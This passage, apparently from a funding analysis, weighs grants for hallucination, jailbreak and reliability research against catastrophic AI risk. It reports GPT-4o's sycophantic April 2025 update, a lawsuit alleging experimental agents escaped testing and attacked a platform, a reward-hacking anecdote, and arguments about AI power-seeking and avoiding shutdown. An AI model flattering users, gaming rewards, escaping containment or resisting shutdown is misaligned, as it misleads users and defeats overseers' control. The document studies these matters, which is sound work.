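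Users also fail to notice some errors. Someone who asks a chatbot when a restaurant closes will soon find out whether the answer was right, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may never find out, and may not blame the chatbot if they fall ill. Customers therefore reward only the accuracy they can notice. Errors that affect small groups are also easy to miss, such as the worse answers that Spanish-speaking voters got in both tests of election information.

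Independent tests and published methods have a different problem because they are public goods. Once someone has published a good test of medical advice, every developer can use it without paying, so each has a reason to wait for another to fund it. Developers can avoid this by sharing the cost. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). But companies that write their own standards have an obvious interest in being found to meet them. A foundation could add something by paying for tests that the companies do not control.

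Market incentives also do little to make unmaintained models safer. A company that sells access to a model can fix it for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone switch to a better version, and earns nothing from most of the people who keep running the old one. People who have the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so better refusals offer little protection against anyone determined to misuse it.

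### The flattery of April 2025

Companies may also find that pleasing users pays better than being accurate. The best-documented example began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

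OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can favour flattery. OpenAI believes that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

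OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared results for a small number of users given the new version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched because of the good signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

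This is evidence that a company can make its product worse for users by giving them what they approve of. It doesn't prove that OpenAI put profit ahead of truth, because OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue and usage was only one of several things the A/B test measured. Giving users what they approve of could easily make hallucination worse too, since someone who doesn't know that a confident answer is false may give it a thumbs-up and give "I don't know" a thumbs-down.

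The episode also offers some support for leaving problems to companies, since OpenAI restored the old version within about five days. But people are much more likely to notice a chatbot that flatters them in every conversation than a wrong answer about one county's deadline for postal ballots.

According to OpenAI's account, the tests that could block a launch in the spring of 2025 dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination, but mainly to track progress, so a bad result on those tests generally could not stop a launch. The company promised to start treating hallucination and unreliability as reasons to hold a model back, even when it could not measure them perfectly. A funder could ask whether it has delayed any launch for those reasons since.

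### Sorting the three problems

The table applies these conditions to each problem. "Strong" means that the condition gives a company much less reason to pay for a fix.

| Why a company may not pay | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Poor reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim is not the customer | Moderate: mostly users, but also people the model defames | Strong: victims of fraud, theft and hacking | Weak for business agents; moderate where an airline's passengers bear the loss |
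| Users cannot see the error | Strong in medicine and law, weak for facts they soon check | Strong: victims seldom know that a model was involved | Moderate: one run looks fine, but a business sees thousands |
| Pleasing users pays better | Moderate: confident guesses can please more than "I don't know" | Moderate: strict refusals annoy honest customers | Weak |
| The result is a public good | Strong for independent tests | Strong for published defences | Strong for shared tests of repeated runs |
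| Nobody maintains the model | Strong for old open-weight models | Strong, because users can also remove the refusals | Strong for old open-weight models |

Grants are least needed to make business agents reliable. An airline that uses an agent to handle refunds pays the developer, can count the refunds that fail and can switch to another developer, so the developer gains a good deal from each improvement. Grants are more promising for kinds of reliability that individual users need but cannot check, such as whether medical advice stays the same when someone rewords the question.

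Companies' incentive to reduce hallucination varies more. They have good reason to stop chatbots from inventing facts that users check, but less reason to get them to decline to answer when nobody will discover the mistake.

The leading companies spend heavily on preventing jailbreaks, though they would have very little commercial reason to if they considered only who the victims are. They do it partly because they fear catastrophe and partly because governments can take a product off the market. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over one jailbreak, it gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to act than a few hundred scam victims could. Governments apply that kind of pressure mainly over biology and hacking, so any gap in funding is more likely to be in defences against fraud and other ordinary crime.

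### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits can raise g by making a company pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. How much they raise it depends on what courts have decided, and so far courts have decided much less than people have alleged.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the best-known decision, Moffatt v. Air Canada, from February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled for Moffatt.

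The award was only about C$812 with interest and fees, so the principle matters more than the money. A thousand such awards would not pay for a large research project. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also held the airline liable, not the company that built the chatbot, so a developer is affected only indirectly, if its business customers start demanding a more reliable product.

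Courts have been less willing to make developers pay. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and to the fact that the journalist who received the false claim had not believed it. Similarly, when a judge fines someone for citing a case that a model invented, the model's developer usually pays nothing.

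The states are now trying to change this. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

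The Iowa suit also accuses the company of failing to give proper warnings (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology".

These are still allegations, but OpenAI has reason to take them seriously. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, note that the states are following the model of New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of child safety claims by nearly every state. Even a 10% chance of a settlement a tenth that size would give OpenAI an expected cost of $180 million.

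That money would pay for a lot of research, but OpenAI would probably spend it on what the states complain about. The suits are mainly about children, so the cheapest response may be age checks, parental controls and warnings. The claim about false medical advice is the most directly relevant to hallucination and reliability. The suits will therefore probably bring forward t₀, the date of a fix without the grant, more for medical errors than for invented court cases.

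California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of experimental AI agents got out of OpenAI's testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit has almost nothing to do with hallucination.

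The same complaint acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases, but objects that the company left them out during testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's press release, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. Many people would apply that principle to hallucination too. But if the suit changes anything, it will probably change how OpenAI contains its test agents, and the company may even move safety staff from other work to do that.

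Insurers can put pressure on businesses that deploy chatbots. They can refuse to cover AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI since January 2026. A business without cover bears the whole loss and has more reason to pay for a reliable model. Insurers can also charge for the risk. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from chatbot errors through Armilla, a start-up that assesses an AI system before insuring it.

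An insurer that prices policies this way needs to know how often each system fails, so it has a reason of its own to pay for testing. It will care mostly about failures that lead to claims, because it pays nothing for errors that the victims never discover.

### What other funders pay for

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of technical AI safety, has deliberately left most hallucination work to the companies. In February 2025 it announced a call for research proposals, on which it expected to spend about $40 million. *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes 21 research areas and stars the ones Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund, including "Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment".

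An ordinary jailbreak proposal from a university group may not meet Open Philanthropy's strict conditions. Open Philanthropy wanted inputs that make a model competently pursue a bad goal, preferably as an agent acting over many steps. It excluded cases in which a model hallucinates, misunderstands or makes a mistake. It also cared more about inputs that set off bad behaviour by accident than about deliberate attacks. For example, an agent that hides customer complaints from its owner to make a shop's figures look better would fit well. An agent that books the wrong flight because it misread a date would not, and a chatbot that a user has tricked into explaining how to break into a car would be a weak example.

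Open Philanthropy said it expected general progress in capability to get rid of failures that come from incompetence, so it chose to leave hallucination to larger models. The result is a shortage of philanthropic money for work on hallucination. Someone who wants to fill that gap needs a reason to think the prediction is wrong. There is one for reliability, because Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency between runs barely improved while accuracy rose. The prediction looks more plausible for plain factual errors.

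Governments have funded both kinds of work. In October 2024 the UK opened a Systemic AI Safety Grants programme worth £8.5 million, with up to £200,000 for each early project. It covered risks such as deepfakes and the use of AI in healthcare. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. Reliability research fits that programme better than it fits Open Philanthropy's own call.

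Foundations that focus on present harms have more money than these programmes but spend it differently. In October 2025 ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, two and a half times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its whole 2025 call for proposals. The plan covers democracy, education, work, culture and security, so most of the money will probably not go to improving models.

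A proposal to reduce hallucination can therefore go unfunded. Funders who know how to judge technical work may expect larger models to solve the problem, and those who care most about present harm may prefer to fund social research and campaigns. This is a better reason to think the work is neglected than the claim that nobody funds work on present harm, but it applies only to foundations, and AI companies may already be funding enough work on the problem.

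### Two claims of neglect

People who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harm both say researchers neglect their subject. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. The yearly number rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers.

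Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrustworthy AI. Only 246 (11.3%) mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract. Silva and Oduro, whose main concern is racial harm, found eight safety papers that mentioned race and none that named Black communities. They argue that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves those communities out.

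The 1.3% understates the work on catastrophic risk, so it is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. The study gave each paper one main topic, so a paper on detecting deception from a model's internals would normally count as interpretability, which had 761 papers. Another 113 were on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The study also left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where AI companies and safety nonprofits publish much of their research on dangerous capabilities.

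The 11.3% figure also doesn't show that the field ignores present harm. The study put truthfulness and reliability in a separate category, so the 2,182 papers exclude most work on hallucination. It also counted 4,226 papers on AI ethics, 3,286 of which mentioned harm to people. Across the two fields, 3,532 of 6,408 papers (55%) mentioned such harm. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed harm discussed elsewhere in a paper.

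Jailbreak research looks well supplied. The study counted 422 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 127 on adversarial robustness and 124 on safeguards, which together make up 31% of the safety papers. Not all of them deal with jailbreaks, but they outnumber the 28 papers on the four catastrophic topics by 24 to 1. This fits with Hendrycks and Mazeika giving adversarial robustness a low score for neglectedness in 2022. About 93% of the safety papers have come out since then.

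Research on systems in use was the rarest kind of work in the study. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, while 0.8% (roughly 17 papers) drew on deployed systems and 0.4% (roughly 9) audited one. Hardly anyone measures what happens after a model makes an error, although a funder needs that information to estimate harm. A grant to follow people who received wrong advice about voting or medicine would probably add more than another collection of jailbreaks.

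Paper counts are still only a rough guide to which research is neglected. They leave out most of what companies do in private, and they give one student's paper the same weight as one that took a large team two years. A small field may also have all the money it can use, while a crowded one still lacks funding for an expensive experiment.

### What to ask a developer

A funder can learn a good deal by asking the companies directly, but should be careful with the answers. A developer may exaggerate its efforts to look responsible, or play them down to get free research. Questions about what it has already done are harder to evade than questions about its priorities.

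- **Do you measure this error in real use, and has a bad result ever delayed a launch?** A company that has never measured an error is unlikely to fix it soon.
- **How many people work on it, and when do they expect to release something?** A team with a date is good evidence that t₀ is close. A general commitment to accuracy is not.
- **Who loses money when this error happens?** If customers do, the company has its own reason to act. If strangers do, the funder should ask what would make the company care, such as a pending lawsuit.
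- **If someone gave you a working method tomorrow, what would stop you using it?** The company might object to slower answers, higher costs or more refusals. Researchers can then aim for a method that avoids the problem, or give up before spending the money.
- **Would you share the data or model access that the project needs?** A developer that refuses may have a better project of its own under way, or may simply not care. Either would weaken the case for the grant.
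- **Would you pay part of the cost?** A company that will gain from the result should be willing to contribute something. If it offers to pay for everything, it probably does not need the foundation.
- **If you solve this yourselves, will you publish how?** A private fix helps only that company's users, so a public version could still help everyone else.

A funder can check some of the answers with former employees, business customers and outside evaluators. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If other developers do the same, these evaluators may be able to say whether a project a company describes exists.

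The funder should convert the answers into a probability for the estimate of t₀. Suppose a grant would produce a fix in two years, and without the grant or any work by the company the problem would last six, giving a benefit window of four years. If there is a 70% chance that the company would release its own fix within the first two years, and otherwise it would do nothing, the expected window falls to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 years. If the funder learns that the company has no team, no test and no date, and cuts the chance to 20%, the window rises to 3.2 years. A few phone calls, which cost almost nothing, can therefore change the estimated value of a grant by more than half.

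## Weighing present harms against catastrophic risk

Even if a hallucination project addresses a real harm that will last for years and that nobody else plans to deal with, funding it still has to do more good than other uses of the money. People who worry about catastrophe doubt that it can, because they think even a small chance of a disaster affecting billions of people outweighs harms that reach thousands.

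### How the size reply works

This reply multiplies two numbers. If a catastrophe would kill N people, and a grant lowers its probability by Δp, the grant saves

Δp × N

lives on average. For a catastrophe that would kill five billion people, lowering the chance by one in a million saves 5,000 lives on average. A project that spares a few thousand people a wasted afternoon or a lost deposit can't compete with that.

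The reply depends on how much the grant would change the risk, Δp, not just on how large the risk is. If nobody knows how to make a catastrophe less likely, Δp is zero and so is the value of the grant, however many people would die.

In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to discuss risks in public, responds with the principle its title refers to, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good rule for deciding what to discuss but less useful for deciding what to fund, because discussing a risk uses few resources, while a grant uses money that could have gone elsewhere.

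### Counting only people alive now

Some versions of the size reply also count people who do not exist yet. If humanity died out, all future generations would lose their chance to live, and they could far outnumber the people alive today. On this view, almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost any present harm.

Shulman and Thornley object in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments that accepted this argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in the risk. Many people also reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A longtermist, someone particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, can answer that extinction may be especially bad without justifying unlimited sacrifice, but then the size of the future is no longer enough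 to settle every comparison between present harms and catastrophic risk.

The case for reducing catastrophic risk can rest on the danger to people alive today alone. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one is therefore 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that each catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, out of a population of fewer than nine billion. On these assumptions, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The same method applied to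 Ord's figure for AI alone gives about 0.6%.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

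These are strong arguments for governments to spend more, but they don't show that a foundation should choose this work over hallucination research. A project passes a cost-benefit test if it is worth more than it costs. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $1 million project that prevented one death from bad medical advice would easily pass too. A foundation can't fund every project that passes, so it has to rank them.

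Leaving out future generations also makes timing more important. A catastrophe in 2100 would kill few of the people alive today, because most will already have died. A funder who counts only present people therefore needs reason to think the danger will come within a few decades.

### Estimates without a track record

No catastrophe has ever killed five billion people, so nobody can check these probabilities against past results. Shulman and Thornley accept this, and rely on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, on statistical models and on trends in technology. They point out that the estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to be above some low value. But they acknowledge that machine learning researchers' answers to one earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording.

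This objection favours work on present harm, but by less than it first seems. Researchers can count and check wrong answers about voting, which they can't do for AI takeovers, but they still have to guess how many votes are lost because of those answers. GiveWell's adjustment would therefore shrink both estimates, though it would usually shrink the one about catastrophe more.

### Whether a grant changes the odds

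Someone who is certain that AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe may still not know how $1 million of safety research would change that risk. The research might produce a method that nobody uses, or one that applies only to a kind of system that companies stop building. It could even increase the risk, if a company released a system it would otherwise have held back because it now had a partial safeguard.

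Hallucination research has the same problem, so this doubt weakens both sides. Present-harm work still gives quicker feedback. Nobody can observe that a catastrophe has become slightly less likely, so a funder has to judge catastrophic-risk work by intermediate results, such as whether a new monitor catches AI agents that misbehave in tests.

### Very small probabilities

Multiplying probability by size can also lead to absurd results. Suppose a stranger says that a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a thousand trillion future lives. The donation would save a thousand lives on average, so a funder who trusted the formula would have to prefer it to saving 900 people for certain. The stranger could outweigh any certain benefit by making up a larger number of lives. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such conclusions "fanaticism", and many regard it as a reason to distrust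 the formula when probabilities are tiny.

The objection that tiny probabilities should not guide funding is strong against arguments that depend on vast numbers of future people. It is much weaker against the version that counts people alive now, because a 1% chance of dying within a decade is not tiny. A single grant changes that chance by only a tiny amount, but the same is true of a single project in any large effort. Suppose a thousand equally useful projects would together lower the chance of catastrophe in the next decade from 1% to 0.9%, so that each lowers it by one in a million. A funder who rejected each project because one in a million is too small to matter would reject them all, and lose a reduction of one in a thousand.

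This answer assumes that the thousand projects together reduce the risk. A funder with no evidence that they do has no more reason to make a small contribution to the field than to accept the stranger's offer.

### Whether the arguments for the risk are sound

A funder might also doubt the reasoning behind the estimates. Many people expect advanced AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

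- power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them;
- many such agents would probably pursue power; and
- they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but the usual arguments mainly support the first. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

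One defence of the stronger claim is that developers will accidentally train AI systems to have bad goals. There are plenty of small examples, such as a system that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants and put a bucket over its head so it could not see them. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand human values much better. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

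Another defence uses mathematical results that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They considered an agent choosing between shutdown, which leaves it in one state for ever, and staying on, which leaves many states open. Most ways of shuffling the values the agent places on the possible outcomes favour staying on. Thorstad answers that counting shuffles is weak evidence of how a trained agent will behave. Shuffling a kind person's values might produce someone who prefers robbing an old lady to helping her across the road, but that doesn't make the kind person likely to rob her.

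Thorstad also imagines giving the agent access to a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. By the same counting argument, most agents would go there. So either developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or counting options does not predict what agents do.

This is a good criticism of the theorem as a forecast. The evidence about language models is weaker, because giving the right answer about tumours is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. A model may explain why an attack like the one alleged in California's complaint against OpenAI is wrong, and still carry it out.

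Thorstad's objection favours present-harm work because it lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe and leaves estimates of present harm unchanged. Thorstad adds that it also makes poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive, so hallucination research would face more competition from those causes. If a funder accepts the objection and cuts the estimated risk to a tenth of its previous value, the grant that saved 5,000 lives on average now saves 500. Many hallucination projects would still do less good than that. A funder would favour those projects only with a much lower estimate of the risk or serious doubts that the grant reduces it.

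Richards and colleagues also doubted the risk because they thought people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence. They doubt that people could do so afterwards, because a system far better than humans at planning and persuasion could find its own resources and helpers. Even with many chances to intervene, people would have to notice the danger in time and know how to stop it, and work on catastrophic risk is partly meant to make that possible.

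### Harms that add up

The size reply treats present harms and catastrophe as separate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can lead to catastrophe. On the usual, "decisive" view, catastrophe comes suddenly, for example when a superintelligence takes over. On the "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already proposed that existing AI could increase existential risks from other sources.

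Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with.

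If this is right, some work on present harm is also work on catastrophic risk, and its supporters can use the size reply themselves. But Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. A harm contributes to a collapse only if it spreads from one institution to another or leaves institutions less able to recover. An invented court case usually does neither, because the other side or the judge finds it and the court carries on. Large amounts of fake evidence that no court could distinguish from real evidence would be much more dangerous. So would an error that AI systems act on and keep passing to one another.

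The accumulative view is also untested. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached. A funder who dismisses AI takeover as speculation therefore needs better evidence for gradual collapse before relying on it. The accumulative view strengthens the case for a present-harm project only if its proponents can explain how the harm it addresses would spread.

### What the experts expect

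Expert surveys offer evidence about how likely catastrophe is, but they may not settle the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in late 2025, with 214 people completing all of them. It covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

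For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no further precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe.

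| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no further precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

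The false information category covers AI systems that inadvertently produce or spread falsehoods, so it includes hallucination. The 12.8% chance of catastrophe is weaker support for hallucination research than it looks, because it uses a much looser definition of catastrophe than Shulman and Thornley do. If losses add up over the five years, a billion users who each lost slightly more than $20 a year to false answers would together pass the $100 billion threshold. That would be a great deal of harm, but very different from five billion deaths.

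For the same reason, the 21.5% does not belong in the size reply with N set at five billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that their panelists were specialists rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Some panelists had nominated themselves, and that option probably attracted people who were already worried.

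Nearly equal severity scores don't mean that the five risks would do equal harm. Level 3 on the scale meant fewer than 100 casualties, and level 5 meant more than a million deaths. A risk certain to reach level 3 has an average score of 3. So does a risk with even chances of level 1 and level 5, but that second risk would kill more than 500,000 people on average.

The last column is more useful to a funder. The experts thought practical precautions could nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, which is some evidence against the view that nothing can be done. But the study did not cover which precautions would work or what they would cost, so funders can't use it to estimate Δp for any grant.

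A larger survey seems to support the opposite view. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written papers on AI. One open-ended question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs.

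O'Donovan and colleagues treat this result as a corrective to the field's focus on distant, speculative risks. It is good evidence that extinction is not the first concern most researchers think of, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A homeowner may worry more about the mortgage than about fire and still buy fire insurance. The result is therefore compatible with a 2022 survey, cited by Shulman and Thornley, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity.

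The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the survey grouped the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The five categories add up to 12%, but the combined share may be somewhat lower because one answer could belong to several. The survey is also old for this subject, with responses from June and July 2024, and only 7.6% of those invited took part.

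It gives little support to hallucination research either. Worries about performance, including hallucination, made up 4.0% of answers, about the same share as worries about existential risk. The most common worry was deliberate misuse, which is closer to what jailbreak research tries to prevent.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Some critics also argue that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harm. If they are right, a foundation that funded work on catastrophic risk would divert other people's attention and money from reducing present harm, as well as its own.

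Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

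As expected, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points.

One result does fit the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Adjusted for the number of tests in the study, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading a few such headlines does not make people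 stop caring about present harm.

But the experiments measured opinions, and the critics also worry about money and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the results count against a simple version of the claim about individuals. It leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues look at how talk of existential risk affects institutions. They examine the argument that it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. They find little evidence of any of these effects. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes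 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or rose, and groups working on present harm kept getting grants. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.

One of the co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a sceptic may want to check their examples. The examples also can't show whether grants for present harm would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, governments do not seem to have become fixated on catastrophe. According to Brookings, policymakers had already moved away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris AI summit.

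The paper also concedes that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help people now but, on some theories of how existential risk arises, do nothing to reduce it.

Foundations face trade-offs like this all the time, whatever happens to public opinion. People can become more worried about two things at once, but if a foundation has $10 million to give away this year, each $1 million for work on hallucination leaves $1 million less for everything else. In the long run, greater concern about AI may bring in more donors and make both budgets larger, but that doesn't help someone choosing between two proposals this month.

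### Where the two aims overlap

The size reply does not count equally against all three kinds of research, because some projects reduce present harm and catastrophic risk together.

Jailbreak research has the best claim to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes two versions of existential risk, including one in which bad actors use a future chatbot to cause enormous harm, for example by making a very lethal virus that takes three weeks to produce symptoms. A model that reliably refuses to help with such a project may also refuse to help with ordinary hacking. Saeri and colleagues argue more generally that safeguards on one model can reduce several risks at once, because the same model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Thorstad's objection barely affects this argument, since the harmful goal comes from the person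 asking for help and the AI system doesn't need to seek power.

How much work on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk depends on the project. A filter for romance scams will do little to stop someone building a weapon. A general method for resisting new attacks could help with both, but this research is less neglected because leading companies already see the danger and work hard on jailbreaks that involve biology. Better chatbot refusals also would not prevent misuse of dangerous systems that have no refusals. For example, researchers once showed that an AI system built to find medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical weapons.

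Reducing the number of invented court citations would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In some subjects, reducing hallucination could make misuse easier. An amateur trying to make a pathogen may fail because a chatbot gets one step wrong, so a more accurate chatbot would be more dangerous unless it also refused to help. Some research on honesty could do more to reduce catastrophic risk, because models that accurately report what they know and what they have done could help people supervise more powerful systems. An applicant for funding would have to show that the method works when a model has a reason to mislead, since a method that stops a model from guessing a stranger's birthday may not stop it from hiding what it did.

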